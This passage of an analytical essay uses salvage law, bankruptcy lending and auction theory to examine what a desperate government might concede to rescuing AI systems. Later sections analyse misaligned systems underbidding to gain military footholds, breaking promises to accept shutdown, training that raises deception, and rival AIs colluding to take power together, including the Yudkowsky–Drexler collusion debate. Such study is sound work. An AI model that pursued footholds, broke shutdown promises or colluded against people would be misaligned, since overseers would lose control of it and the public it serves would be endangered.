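The system that loses the contract would also do damage by working for the enemy. If that cuts the value of the rescue from 100 to 60, the principal will want to pay it to stay out of the war. The system would accept no less than 20, and the principal would pay up to 40. The total concession is therefore at least 50. If the idle system can extract the full 40, the other will hold out for the same profit and demand 50, bringing the total to 90. In this example, the second rescuer is partly a competitor and partly another party the principal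 has to pay.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how a single seller can profit most from such fears. In their model, each potential buyer suffers if a particular other buyer gets the good, and refusing to take part in the sale offers no protection. The seller can collect money even from buyers who get nothing. If a sale would harm the others much more than it would benefit the buyer, the seller earns the most by selling to nobody.

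Their example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other states would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling the weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia also reportedly cancelled debts of about $900 million.

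The model makes the strong assumption that the seller can commit itself to carrying out its threats. The threat to sell to the enemy also depends on who the rescuer is, because a developer in the principal's own country could hardly do so in wartime, while an AI system that controls its own servers could.

### The wreck of the *Richmond*

After a shipwreck in 1849, several rescuers held an auction without competing. *Post et al. v. Jones et al.*, a US Supreme Court decision from the December 1856 term, describes what happened. The whaling ship *Richmond* had been at sea for three years and had nearly filled its hold with oil and whalebone when it ran onto rocks in fog near the Bering Strait. The crew got ashore, but the sea was due to freeze within about twenty days, and the nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away in the Sandwich Islands, now Hawaii.

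Three other whalers arrived within days. The first was the *Elizabeth Frith*, whose captain was the brother of the *Richmond*'s captain. The shipwrecked captain asked his brother to take the crew on board, and told him he could take the oil and needn't hunt any more whales. The *Panama* and the *Junior* followed. The *Junior*'s captain offered to take part of the crew, and said he would take some oil too if they sold it at auction.

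The captains posted notices and held an auction. The *Frith*'s captain bid a dollar a barrel and the others bid 75 cents. The *Richmond*, with its tackle, sold for five dollars. Nobody paid on the spot, and each ship took enough to fill its hold and sailed for home.

The *Richmond* held more oil than all three ships could carry. No captain had to outbid another to fill his ship, so the auction could not push the price up. The rescuers' own lawyer conceded that there had necessarily been no competition, but argued that the auction may have been pointless without being evidence of fraud. The *Junior*'s captain may have wanted an auction so he could own the oil outright, since a rescuer who saves cargo is entitled only to a reward.

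The owners of the *Richmond* sued the owners of the *Frith* and the *Panama* and at first lost. In *Jones et al. v. The Richmond*, the District Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the sale because the alternative was to lose everything. It added that the two ships might have filled their holds with their own catch in three or four days, and that their crews had thrown $1,300 worth of bread and barrel parts overboard to make room. By the court's figures, the two ships owed roughly $1,000 for the oil. Their entire cargoes, including the whales they had caught themselves, sold for just under $50,000 at home.

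A higher court reversed this decision, and the Supreme Court agreed that the sale was void. The sale had taken place where there was "no market, no money, no competition". The rescuers argued that the owners were better off with a bad price than with a total loss. The Court replied that this "proves too much", because it would justify any sale to a rescuer. The same argument would justify any concession below 100 by the desperate principal, since any such concession is better than ruin.

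The court treated the two ships as salvors, who earn a reward for saving a ship or cargo from danger. It awarded them half the value of what they had saved, measured at the Sandwich Islands, plus freight for carrying the owners' half on to New York. With the same share, the rescuer in the running example would get 50, close to the 55 of an even split.

If the *Richmond* had held only one shipload of oil, the three captains would have had to bid against each other for it. The case therefore does not show that three rescuers can never compete, but it suggests that AI systems may not compete if the principal can give all of them what they want. Legal status is one example, because a state can grant it to any number of systems. Computing power is different, because whatever one system receives is unavailable to the others.

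### Courts that set the price afterwards

Modern salvage law gives courts a general power to correct such bargains. Under Article 7 of the 1989 Salvage Convention, which the UK's *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Pollution) Act 1994* reproduces, a tribunal can annul or change a contract if someone signed it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work done. If there was no contract before the danger arose, the reward depends on the value of the property saved, the degree of success and other criteria in the convention, according to Trans-Lex, a database of transnational commercial law.

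Lloyd's Open Form, a standard salvage contract, lets a captain and a salvor agree on a rescue without first agreeing on a price. If they can't settle on one afterwards, an arbitrator in London decides. The captain can therefore get a fair price without a second salvor, and haggling doesn't delay the rescue while the ship sinks.

The reward still has to be large enough to attract rescuers. The International Maritime Organization explains in *International Convention on Salvage* that under the traditional rule of "no cure, no pay", a salvor who towed a leaking tanker away from a vulnerable coast but then lost the ship got nothing, so salvors had little reason to attempt a rescue that would probably fail. The 1989 convention tried to correct this.

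Price caps can also weaken any existing competition. Anderson and Renault cite a finding that a price cap in a search market reduces the benefit of getting a second quote, so fewer buyers ask for one and the average price goes up. A court that struck out only the most extreme concessions might likewise lead fewer principals to seek a second offer and raise the average concession, whereas a court that set the whole reward would not.

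### What could replace the court

Marten's *Third-Party Agreements in the Salvage Context* describes Article 7 as a power that a tribunal exercises, and a desperate principal may have no tribunal to turn to. The remedy worked for the *Richmond*'s owners because the rescuers came home to a country with courts and sold the oil there, so a court could value what they had taken and make them give part of it back. Taking the oil also had not made the rescuers stronger than the court.

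If the rescuer is a developer, much of this still holds, because a government has legal power over a company. The developer might worry that the government would judge its own case, and would probably want a foreign arbitrator or advance payment before agreeing to leave the price open.

A tribunal would find it much harder to enforce a ruling against an AI system that controls its own servers, and the concession may make enforcement harder still. Once the system had received weapons and robot factories, it could use them to resist a tribunal that tried to revise the deal and take them back.

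A third party could hold the concession until the danger has passed. For example, a neutral state could keep control of a promised data centre and release it in stages after an arbitrator had set the reward. This might work for money and computing time, but it would not work for access that the rescuer needs during the rescue, such as control of a weapons network.

Under an open contract, the AI system would also have to trust humans to reward it after it had saved the principal. A misaligned AI that expected the principal to shut it down as soon as the war ended would want the concession before it helped. Other AI systems might be strong enough to enforce an award against either side, but they would have to be willing to act against another AI system. The principal would also then depend on them.

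### Loans to bankrupt companies

Bankrupt companies provide much better data on desperate buyers than shipwrecks do. In the United States, a company can keep operating under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code while it restructures its debts, but it often needs a new loan to do so. Without one, it may have to close and sell its assets. In *Loans to Chapter 11 Firms*, Eckbo, Li and Wang (2023) collected the terms of 545 such loans made to 359 large public companies between 2002 and 2019, mostly from court documents.

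These loans were very safe. Every lender in the sample got back all of its principal and interest. Eckbo and colleagues counted about 1,200 such loans going back to 1988 and found only one that was not repaid in full. They judged the loans no riskier than investment-grade loans, which go to financially sound companies.

The loans were still expensive. On average, borrowers paid 6.58 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark interest rate. That is almost five times the margin on comparable investment-grade loans and nearly double the margin on comparable loans to risky companies outside bankruptcy. It is about 2 percentage points more than the same companies paid within the year before they filed for bankruptcy.

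Higher monitoring costs might explain part of the difference, although the lenders already charged separate fees nearly three times those on loans to risky companies outside bankruptcy, and some borrowers also reimbursed their expenses. Perhaps only skilled lenders make these loans, in which case the repayment record understates the risk. Eckbo and colleagues consider it most plausible that lenders with strong bargaining power took a share of the value the loan preserved.

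Few lenders competed for these loans. The sample contains 362 loan packages, and in 70% of them the borrower told the court that it had approached possible lenders. Only a third attracted more than one interested lender, and only 32 went to a formal round of bidding. Borrowers that approached more lenders did not get lower margins. But when more than three lenders were interested, the margin was 1.52 percentage points lower, or about a quarter. Those borrowers may have been more attractive in ways that the regressions miss, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

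The lack of bidders had causes familiar from the theory. Borrowers negotiated in a hurry. They also had to be careful about whom they approached, because suppliers who heard of a coming bankruptcy could take fright and stop deliveries. Each extra approach therefore carried a cost, as in Diamond's argument. The companies' existing secured lenders, who already had claims on their assets, could also refuse to let a newcomer's loan rank ahead of theirs. These lenders supplied 79% of the loans.

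A judge has to approve each loan, but Eckbo and colleagues found only three cases in which the borrower failed to get final approval. When Lyondell Chemical asked a judge to approve an $8 billion loan in 2009, its lawyer said the question was "Is this DIP better than a liquidation?" ("DIP" is short for debtor in possession, the usual name for these loans.) The Supreme Court rejected this argument in the case of the *Richmond*. But a salvage court rules when the cargo is already safe, while a bankruptcy judge has to rule while the company is still in danger and refusing the loan might destroy it.

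The lenders still got nowhere near everything. The average loan package was about 15% of the borrower's book assets and lasted ten months, so a margin of 6.58 percentage points would cost the borrower roughly 0.8% of its assets. If the loan saved a tenth of the company's value, the lender's margin was less than a tenth of the gain. The study is good evidence that desperation weakens competition, but not that it pushes the concession close to 100.

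The companies also made concessions besides interest. About a fifth of the loans required the company to hire particular people, such as a chief restructuring officer. About 28% let lenders move some of their old, riskier debt into the new, protected loan. In 71% of the loans, a change of control of the company counted as a default. These terms are closer than interest is to what an AI system might want from a government, and it is much harder to measure how much a borrower gives up by accepting them.

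### Arranging rescuers before the crisis

Most of these difficulties come from bargaining too late. A government at peace could ask several developers for offers at once, test their systems, and connect two of those systems to the networks they would have to defend. It would have time to compare offers, and its fallback if talks failed would be far better than ruin.

Under an ultimatum, a second rescuer that is equally good and ready to act would save the government 90. If there is a 5% chance of a crisis in a given year, keeping that rescuer ready is worth up to 4.5 a year to the government (5% of 90).

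The price in the contract is probably the least reliable part of such an arrangement. Once the crisis begins, a rescuer can refuse to act on the old terms, and no court could force it to act in time. The principal's protection is a second system that could take over within hours, because if one system reopens the terms, the principal can turn to the other. If both reopen them, they still have to bid against each other, since the principal can compare their demands immediately and switch easily.

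The bankruptcy evidence suggests that one early relationship is not enough to secure a cheaper rescue. More than half of the loans came from existing secured lenders that had also lent to the company in the previous five years. They charged slightly lower margins than other existing secured lenders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eckbo and colleagues also checked whether lenders had competed for their position by offering cheap loans in good times, as the two AI systems in the air-defence example might, and found no sign of it. The existing lenders could also block newcomers. A government that gave one AI system control over its networks in advance might create the same problem, because that system could keep a replacement out.

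Such an arrangement would also go out of date quickly. Suppose the two systems are equally good when the government signs, but by the time of the crisis one has fallen behind and offers a rescue worth only 20. The concession under an ultimatum is then 90. The government would have to retest the systems whenever one developer pulled ahead, and replace any system that had fallen too far behind.

A large war could also exhaust the supply of rescuers. If ten states have standby contracts with the same two developers and all call for help in the same week, the developers may not have enough computing power for everyone. The states would then be bidding against each other for it. To prevent this, a state would have to pay for capacity that stays idle until it is needed, preferably on servers in its own territory.

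Preparation also exposes the government to two AI systems before any crisis. If either is misaligned, the government has already given it a foothold to protect against a war that may never come. The government could reduce this risk by keeping the standby system disconnected, but switching to that system would then take longer, and it would put less competitive pressure on its rival.

Rich countries with several AI developers could do most of this. The Pentagon was in roughly this position in its dispute with Anthropic. The states that Shulman expects AI systems to approach would find it much harder, because the governments that host the leading developers might forbid any contract with such states. A ruler who fears a coup could also reveal his weakness to his enemies by asking several companies for help in advance.

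## The case that a contest on terms picks the wrong rescuer

A government that gets several AI systems to bid against each other still has to give one of them the job. Whichever system runs its air defences gains a foothold there, however little it asked for. Competition can push the stated concession down to 10, but it doesn't make the winner trustworthy, and it may favour the least trustworthy systems.

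### An AI system that would pay to be chosen

Suppose two systems offer rescues that look identical to the principal, and each gives up 10 to provide one. The first system is honest and wants only the concession, so it cannot ask for less than 10 without losing out. The second is misaligned and expects to gain 60 from the foothold the rescue gives it, perhaps by copying itself onto military servers. It expects a net gain of 50 even if the principal concedes nothing, so it could demand −50 and still break even. A negative demand means that the system asks for no concession and gives the principal something beyond the rescue, such as new factories.

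The misaligned system therefore wins any contest on terms, and it only has to ask for slightly less than 10 to beat the honest system. Demands would fall towards −50 only if two misaligned systems were bidding against each other. In either case the principal would think it had got a good deal.

This argument applies auction theory to AI and is not an observed result. It also assumes that the honest system gains nothing from the rescue except the concession. An AI system that cared about the people it was saving might work for nothing too, and if it valued their rescue at 70, it could bid as low as −60 and win. The argument holds only if misaligned systems want the job more than honest ones do, for reasons that don't appear in the contract. That seems likely when the job gives access to an army.

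Adding rescuers can make the problem worse. Suppose each system has a one-in-five chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, and every misaligned system betrays the principal if it wins. An honest system then wins only if all the bidders are honest. As before, the principal keeps 90 if an honest system wins at 10, and gets −100 if it is betrayed.

| Number of bidders | Chance that a misaligned system wins | Principal's average result |
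|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 22 |
| 3 | 49% | −3 |
| 5 | 67% | −38 |
| 10 | 89% | −80 |

If the principal instead picked one system at random and split the surplus evenly with it, the chance of betrayal would be 20% and the average result would be 16, slightly worse than a contest between two systems and much better than a contest among five. A contest between two systems beats an even split with one if each system is at least 76% likely to be honest. With three systems, the threshold rises to 87%.

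The comparison changes if the lone rescuer can make an ultimatum. The principal then keeps nothing from an honest rescuer and gets −100 from a misaligned one, so any risk of betrayal makes ruin the better choice. A contest between two systems is still worth holding if each is at least 73% likely to be honest. A principal who thinks betrayal is no worse than defeat would accept even more risk. With the original one-in-five chance, that principal would prefer a contest among as many as four bidders to an even split with a single rescuer.

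The table also depends on misalignment being independent across systems. If developers trained all the systems in the same way, so that any flaw in one was in all of them, the systems would be either all honest or all misaligned, and adding bidders would leave the risk at 20%.

### Buying when the quality is hidden

Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary suppliers, where a builder who offers a low price may be planning to use bad materials. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) analysed purchases in which each seller knows the quality of its own product but the buyer doesn't. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient in such cases, and that the best method is often to make the suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers, one at a time in a set order. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that awarding the contract to the lowest bidder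 typically gets the buyer the lowest-quality object.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates the condition that decides between the methods when the sellers look alike to the buyer. Let *q* be the quality of a seller's product, which is also the least the seller would accept for it, and let *v*(*q*) be its value to the buyer. The buyer's virtual surplus is

*v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*),

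where *F*(*q*) is the probability that a seller's quality is no higher than *q*, and *f*(*q*) is the density of that distribution. The last term is the extra profit that the buyer has to leave to cheap sellers so that they don't pretend to be expensive ones. If the virtual surplus falls as quality rises, an ordinary auction with a maximum price is best for the buyer. If it rises throughout, the buyer should give up on bidding and choose a seller at random.

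When quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the virtual surplus is *v*(*q*) − 2*q*. The auction is the right choice if value rises by less than two units for each extra unit of cost, and the random choice is right if it rises by more than two. In the rescue example, the least an honest system would accept is 60 higher than the least a misaligned one would, but the honest system is worth about 200 more to the principal. The threshold of two doesn't carry over exactly to a case with only two kinds of seller, but a ratio of extra value to extra cost above three suggests that an ordinary auction is a poor choice.

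Sellers in these models can bid low because they save money on quality, whereas the misaligned system asks for little because it gets something else out of the job. Either way, the most eager seller gives the buyer the worst deal. The original version of the problem also applies to developers. If safety testing accounts for 4 of a careful developer's cost of 10, a developer that skips the tests can bid 6 and win, even if no AI system has planned anything.

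Lopomo, Persico and Villa propose a compromise called the lowball lottery auction in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (2022). The buyer accepts no bids below a floor price and draws lots if several suppliers bid the floor. In their example, two suppliers have costs between 0 and 1, and a supplier with cost *c* provides something worth 4*c* − 2*c*² to the buyer. An ordinary auction and a pure lottery each leave the buyer with about 0.33 on average, while an auction with a floor of 0.75 leaves about 0.37. They also note that additional bidders may make the buyer worse off in an ordinary auction, but not in one with the best floor.

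Public procurement offers some evidence that the problem is real. Lopomo and colleagues cite the economist Francesco Decarolis's finding that delays and cost overruns tended to be lower when an auction format chose winners almost at random than when the lowest bidder won. Persico warned, in Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned about Quality*, that rules requiring the buyer to take the lowest bid attract "fly-by-night operations starting up with a post-office box".

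With a floor of 10 in the rescue example, the honest and misaligned systems would all bid 10, and the principal would draw lots. The chance of betrayal would stay at 20% however many systems bid, and the principal's average result would be 52, better than any in the table. The principal might not need a formal floor if it treated every demand below 10 as a warning sign, because misaligned systems would then ask for 10 to avoid suspicion.

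But the principal would have to know that an honest rescue costs 10. If it set the floor at 5 by mistake, the misaligned systems would bid below 10 and win again. They could also compete in ways the floor doesn't cover, such as offering to start two days sooner. Enforcing the floor would also require a government that is losing a war to turn down free factories.

The principal could instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers, offering slightly more than 10 to one rescuer and going to the next if it refused. The other rescuers would make the principal's threat to walk away believable, even if they never bid. But each refusal would use up time and weaken that threat, and the last rescuer could hold out for much more.

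### Promises that cost nothing to break

Rescuers can also compete by promising to behave well, for example by promising to accept a shutdown after the war or to hand back control of the weapons. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng, 2001) helps explain why the least reliable bidder might promise the most. It analyses an auction for something that turns out to be either valuable or worthless once the winner owns it. The bidders differ only in how much money they have. A winner that declares bankruptcy loses its money but doesn't have to pay the rest of its bid.

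Suppose a radio licence is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and borrowing is free. A bidder with only 10 can bid 90 and break even on average, since it gains 10 if the licence is valuable and loses its 10 if it isn't. A bidder with 80 would lose money on average by bidding more than 50, because it would have to pay its whole bid even for a worthless licence. The poorer bidder therefore wins with a bid far above the licence's average value, and defaults half the time. Zheng shows that the order reverses when borrowing is expensive enough, because poorer bidders would have to borrow more to honour their bids.

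He wrote the paper to explain a 1996 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold a block of radio frequencies and let the winners pay in instalments at a below-market interest rate. The winning bids came to $10.2 billion, almost three times as much per consumer as in previous auctions of similar frequencies. Many of the winners then declared bankruptcy, and the FCC collected almost none of the money. When it re-auctioned the returned licences in March 1999, it raised only about $400 million. In *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan* (2009), Zheng argued that a government rescue plan for banks' bad assets could have a similar result, with moderately poor bidders outbidding rich ones and then defaulting on government loans.

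Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. In *Common value auctions with default*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, people bid more aggressively when they could default, and the auctioneer always did better by not allowing default.

A system that promises to accept a shutdown doesn't have to act on that promise until later. If it intends to break the promise, it risks only what the principal could take away afterwards, which may be nothing, so it can agree more readily than a system that intends to comply and expects to be shut down. A principal who chooses the rescuer that accepts the strictest conditions may therefore choose the one that takes them least seriously.

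The obvious remedy is to require bidders to perform in advance. Zheng cites earlier work showing that bidders become more aggressive when the seller requires a smaller security deposit. An AI system's equivalent of a deposit might be running only on servers the principal can switch off. This would probably deter a misaligned system more than an honest one, because it would make the foothold less valuable. It would not help if the system could copy itself elsewhere once it had access to the principal's networks.

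### Training AI systems to win

The argument so far has treated each system's honesty as fixed before the contest. But the contest could also make systems less honest if developers train them to win. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini, another language model, then played twenty people with different biographies, who each chose between the two. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look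 for false or harmful content.

The trained models won slightly more often. Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time, while Qwen's hardly improved. The largest gain was Qwen's on social media, where it won about 57.5% of the time.

Deceptive content also increased in most cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. With the second training method, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For example, one pitch under this method described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In elections, disinformation rose by roughly a quarter for both models.

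The experiment's main weakness is its simulated audience. Its members saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check claims against the facts, and neither competitor could respond to the other's message. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. They also showed pitches from Llama to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but not whether people would have objected to the false ones had they known they were false.

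The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

This is modest evidence that training for approval can make an AI system's claims less true. The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, and the models had no foothold to gain. But a desperate principal, like the simulated audience, has to choose between pitches it can't check.

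### Rivals as informers

An honest system that is about to lose has a good reason to expose its competitor, because showing that the competitor is misaligned would leave the honest system as the only acceptable rescuer. In Collina and colleagues' model, a similar motive produces honest advice when the advisers' biases offset each other.

However, the misaligned system has the same motive to accuse the honest one. If both systems accuse each other whatever the truth, the principal learns nothing from the accusations unless it can check them. Rivals can make some checks much easier. Finding a hidden account in a large air-defence program might take months, but once a rival has pointed to the right line, an engineer might confirm it in minutes.

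Suppose that one of two bidders is misaligned and always asks for less, and that tips from rivals expose it half the time and never incriminate the honest bidder. If the principal accepts the less demanding offer whenever the tips reveal nothing, the chance of choosing the misaligned system falls from 100% to 50%. If the principal chooses at random in those cases, the chance falls to 25%. Tips from rivals therefore protect the principal better when it isn't also choosing by terms.

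Evidence about intentions is much harder to produce. A rival could point to past betrayals, if there were any, but a system that plans to behave perfectly until the war is over may have left no evidence. If the first sign of betrayal is that the system has taken control of the principal's weapons, a rival's warning comes too late.

Exposing a bad rescuer leaves the principal with one seller, so the concession rises from 10 back to 55 or even 100. The principal should usually accept that to avoid betrayal, but it also knows that its informant benefits. Some AI systems might also decline to report a rival that was plotting against humans.

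### Paying for results

A principal that can measure quality can make it part of the contest. Asker and Cantillon (2010) describe scoring auctions, in which the buyer announces how it will rank offers and suppliers bid on every aspect of the product as well as price. This is the best method for the buyer when a single number captures what each supplier privately knows about its costs.

A principal can verify only some parts of a rescue. It will know whether the capital held, and it could refuse to pay if the capital fell, but it may not know whether the system left copies of itself on military servers. Paying by results rewards the part that a misaligned system already has every reason to do well, since it gains its foothold by winning the war for the principal.

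The principal could instead withhold the concession until it was satisfied that the system had not betrayed it. But if the concession were 10, a misaligned system would risk only 10 to gain 60. If the principal were certain to catch any betrayal, it would have to promise at least 60 to make good behaviour the better choice. If it caught only half of all betrayals, it would have to promise 120, which is more than the rescue is worth.

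Competition works against this remedy because it drives the concession down towards the rescuer's cost. The principal might do better to pay 60 to a rescuer it can monitor than 10 to one it can't. Even then, the principal must be able to refuse payment after a betrayal, which it couldn't do if the rescuer had used its foothold to take over the government and could pay itself.

### A reputation to protect

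Ordinary buyers often rely on repeat business to get quality they can't verify. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2017), in *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick*, show that a buyer who holds repeated auctions can obtain such quality by setting the maximum price strategically. Lopomo and colleagues cite a model in which the threat of exclusion from future contracts sustains quality and the buyer may want to limit the number of bidders. This is probably because a supplier with many competitors expects little future business and so has less to lose from exclusion.

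A rescue may happen only once, but a developer usually has other customers. Suppose again that the developer could save 4 by skipping its safety tests. If skipping them raised the chance of a scandal by 10 percentage points, the tests would be worth doing if a scandal would cost the developer more than 40 in lost business. An established company with many clients might easily lose that much, whereas a new company with no other customers would not. The principal could therefore limit the contest to developers with a lot of business to lose, even if only two remained.

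This gives the developer a reason to look for misalignment, but looking doesn't help if the tests can't find it. The developer would then offer a misaligned system in good faith and for a fair price. The system's record with other customers might be spotless, because a system waiting for access to an army would have little reason to misbehave while answering customer emails.

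## The case that rival AI systems would side with one another

So far, each AI system has tried to win the contract for itself. But the systems might do better by siding with one another. They could all refuse to undercut each other, keep quiet about their rivals' plans, or take power together and divide it.

Writers on AI safety have argued mostly about joint takeovers, because they worry about human control of AI in general and not about what an AI could demand for a rescue. Their arguments also apply to rescues, although a system can break ranks over terms just by asking for less, while one that betrays a takeover plot has to convince people that the plot exists.

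### Cooperation through prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in 2022 that rival AI systems would collude. He was debating Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, whose side of the exchange appears in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. Yudkowsky imagined people putting twenty AI systems, each far more intelligent than any human, in a situation where each is supposed to betray the others but all would be better off if they cooperated. He thought it was hubris to expect such systems to settle for the worse outcome. Each could work out how the others would probably behave, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

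Suppose, as before, that two systems can each provide a rescue worth 100 at a cost of 10. If both demand 100, the principal picks one at random, and each earns 45 on average. If only one undercuts, it wins the contract and earns almost 90. If both undercut, their demands fall to 10 and neither earns anything. Undercutting is never worse than holding out, whatever the other system does, but both systems earn less if both undercut than if both hold out. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two parties who each act in their own interest and both end up worse off.

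Now suppose that each system predicts its rival's choice correctly with probability *p*, and that the rival holds out only if it predicts that the system will too. A system that holds out earns 45*p* on average, because it gets its half share only when its rival predicts its choice correctly. A system that undercuts earns about 90(1 − *p*), because it wins only when its rival wrongly predicts that it will hold out. Holding out is therefore better if *p* is above two-thirds. At 90% accuracy, holding out earns about 41 and undercutting earns 9.

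Rival systems can hold out together without loyalty or an agreement, but only if they reason in a particular way. If a system treats its rival's prediction as already fixed, it will undercut the rival however accurate the prediction is, because undercutting can only help it. If it instead chooses the policy that does best against a rival that can predict its choice, it will hold out. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to reason in the second way. Philosophers still disagree about which approach is rational, and future AI systems may not all adopt the same one.

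The rival systems would also have to predict each other accurately. One argument that they could is that there are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly, so very capable systems should come to think alike. Each could then predict its rival by examining its own reasoning. This is most plausible for copies of the same system. Two excellent reasoners with different goals and information can still make different choices, and a rescuer may not know what the principal has offered its rival.

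Very capable AI systems might be able to read each other's goals from their internal workings. They could then jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted average of those goals and give it all their resources. Developers can't yet read an AI system's goals reliably, so the systems would have to work out how to do this themselves. If people worked it out first, a principal could use the same method to choose an honest rescuer.

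Yudkowsky argues that AI systems would leave people out of such an arrangement even if they had no special sympathy for each other. People can't model an AI system's thinking well enough to know whether it will cooperate, so they can't make their own cooperation depend on the AI's. He added that anyone who could make such predictions wouldn't need to play several AI systems off against each other, because they could negotiate with one.

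This is a good reason to doubt that people could join a lasting alliance with AI systems, but it matters less for a simple sale. The principal can accept a lower demand without understanding the rescuer, but the rescuer has to prefer that sale to what it expects from cooperating with its rivals.

### Whether people could join the coalition

Another participant in the 2022 exchange objected that AI systems with different long-term goals would compete for the same resources, so any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the others. The Western allies and the Soviet Union, for example, fought Germany together and became adversaries soon after they won. People would be just another party with its own goals, so system A might as easily join people against system B as join B against people.

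The reply was that rivals can still gain a great deal by cooperating. Suppose two AI systems each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people switch both systems off, each gets 0. If the systems overpower people and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, so both prefer the coin toss to being switched off, even though each would rather be certain of control.

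The answer changes if their goals are exact opposites, so that each system values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0 on average, the same as being switched off. Yudkowsky accepted that at least one of two such systems might have a reason to betray the other, but he thought building them would be dangerous and far beyond current training methods. His opponent answered that reversing a goal is easy, since one system can maximise what the other minimises. That is true of a goal someone has written down, but a language model also picks up unwritten goals in training.

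The coin-toss example shows that two AI systems can gain by allying against people, but not that they would gain more than either could by allying with people. That depends on what each possible ally can contribute. People who can switch off AI systems threaten all of them, but are also useful to a system that wants its rivals switched off. Desperation weakens a government's negotiating position, and it also makes the government a less useful ally, because its power stations may be under attack and the enemy may soon own its data centres.

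Stronger parties don't always unite against weaker ones. European empires fought each other for colonies and recruited local allies. But these alliances often did little for the local allies in the long run. The Aztecs' local enemies, for example, sided with Spain and ended up under Spanish rule.

The prospects are better if some of the AI systems care about people, even imperfectly. Systems with different flaws might ally around shared goals, such as keeping people alive, and their flaws might partly cancel out, as the advisers' biases do in Collina and colleagues' model. Another participant in the exchange still pictured the systems killing everyone and dividing up the universe, though that universe might now contain a little of what people would have liked.

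### Drexler's conditions

Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion by choosing how to build and use AI systems. He made this case in section 20 of his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The argument concerns systems that answer questions with superhuman skill and might lie. People don't have to trust any one of them if they can use some to check others.

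The 2025 version places these systems in a larger organisation. Competing AI models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while separate systems monitor them and report to people. Drexler compares this to how human organisations divide up work that no single person could do.

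*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

1. There are many participants.
2. Collusion fails unless everyone takes part.
3. The participants have different histories and may have opposed objectives.
4. They can exchange information only through limited channels.
5. Each decision is a single move, and the participants can observe little of what the others do.
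6. They don't share knowledge about the strategic situation.

The opposite conditions make collusion easier. Drexler also notes that developers often have other reasons to create the conditions on his list. For example, someone who wants reliable answers would consult several different systems and have other systems check the answers for mistakes.

Drexler was trying to refute the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, so he needed only some workable arrangement in which they wouldn't. He told Yudkowsky that dismissing promising approaches would require "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligent systems would betray one another, but wanted to know whether developers could get such systems from current training methods before it was too late.

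Adam Jermyn, another participant, thought Drexler had set an unhelpful standard, because people choosing between safety strategies need to know how likely each is to work. Jermyn considered collusion between copies of the same system reasonably likely. Drexler agreed that copies need special care. He suggested counting several copies as a single source of information for some purposes, and using different systems to propose and to criticise. Testers could also restart a saved copy many times under varied conditions, which would make lying riskier for the copy.

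The two sides were closer on less capable systems. Yudkowsky could believe that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asked how those systems would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at engineering, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrived.

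A desperate principal only needs a system that can win its war but can't coordinate with a rival it has never met. Such systems may exist for a while, though winning a war could require much of the same skill at predicting opponents that coordination does.

Yudkowsky also thought it was dangerous to have AI systems spy on each other, because they would have to think about deception and other minds. He preferred a system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds at all. That precaution is hard to combine with a military rescue, since deceiving the enemy is part of fighting a war.

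### What a principal at war could count on

Drexler's conditions describe an organisation designed in advance, but a principal at war has to use whichever rescuers are available and can meet only some of the conditions.

| Condition that hinders collusion | In an organisation designed for it | For a principal at war |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | People can add more proposers and critics | Only a few systems may be able to provide the rescue |
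| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One honest critic can expose a false answer | One low offer breaks collusion over terms, but a takeover may not need every system |
| Different histories and objectives | Developers can train systems for opposed roles | The principal has to accept the systems that developers have already trained |
| Limited communication | People choose which systems exchange information | The principal can't isolate a rescuer that controls its own servers |
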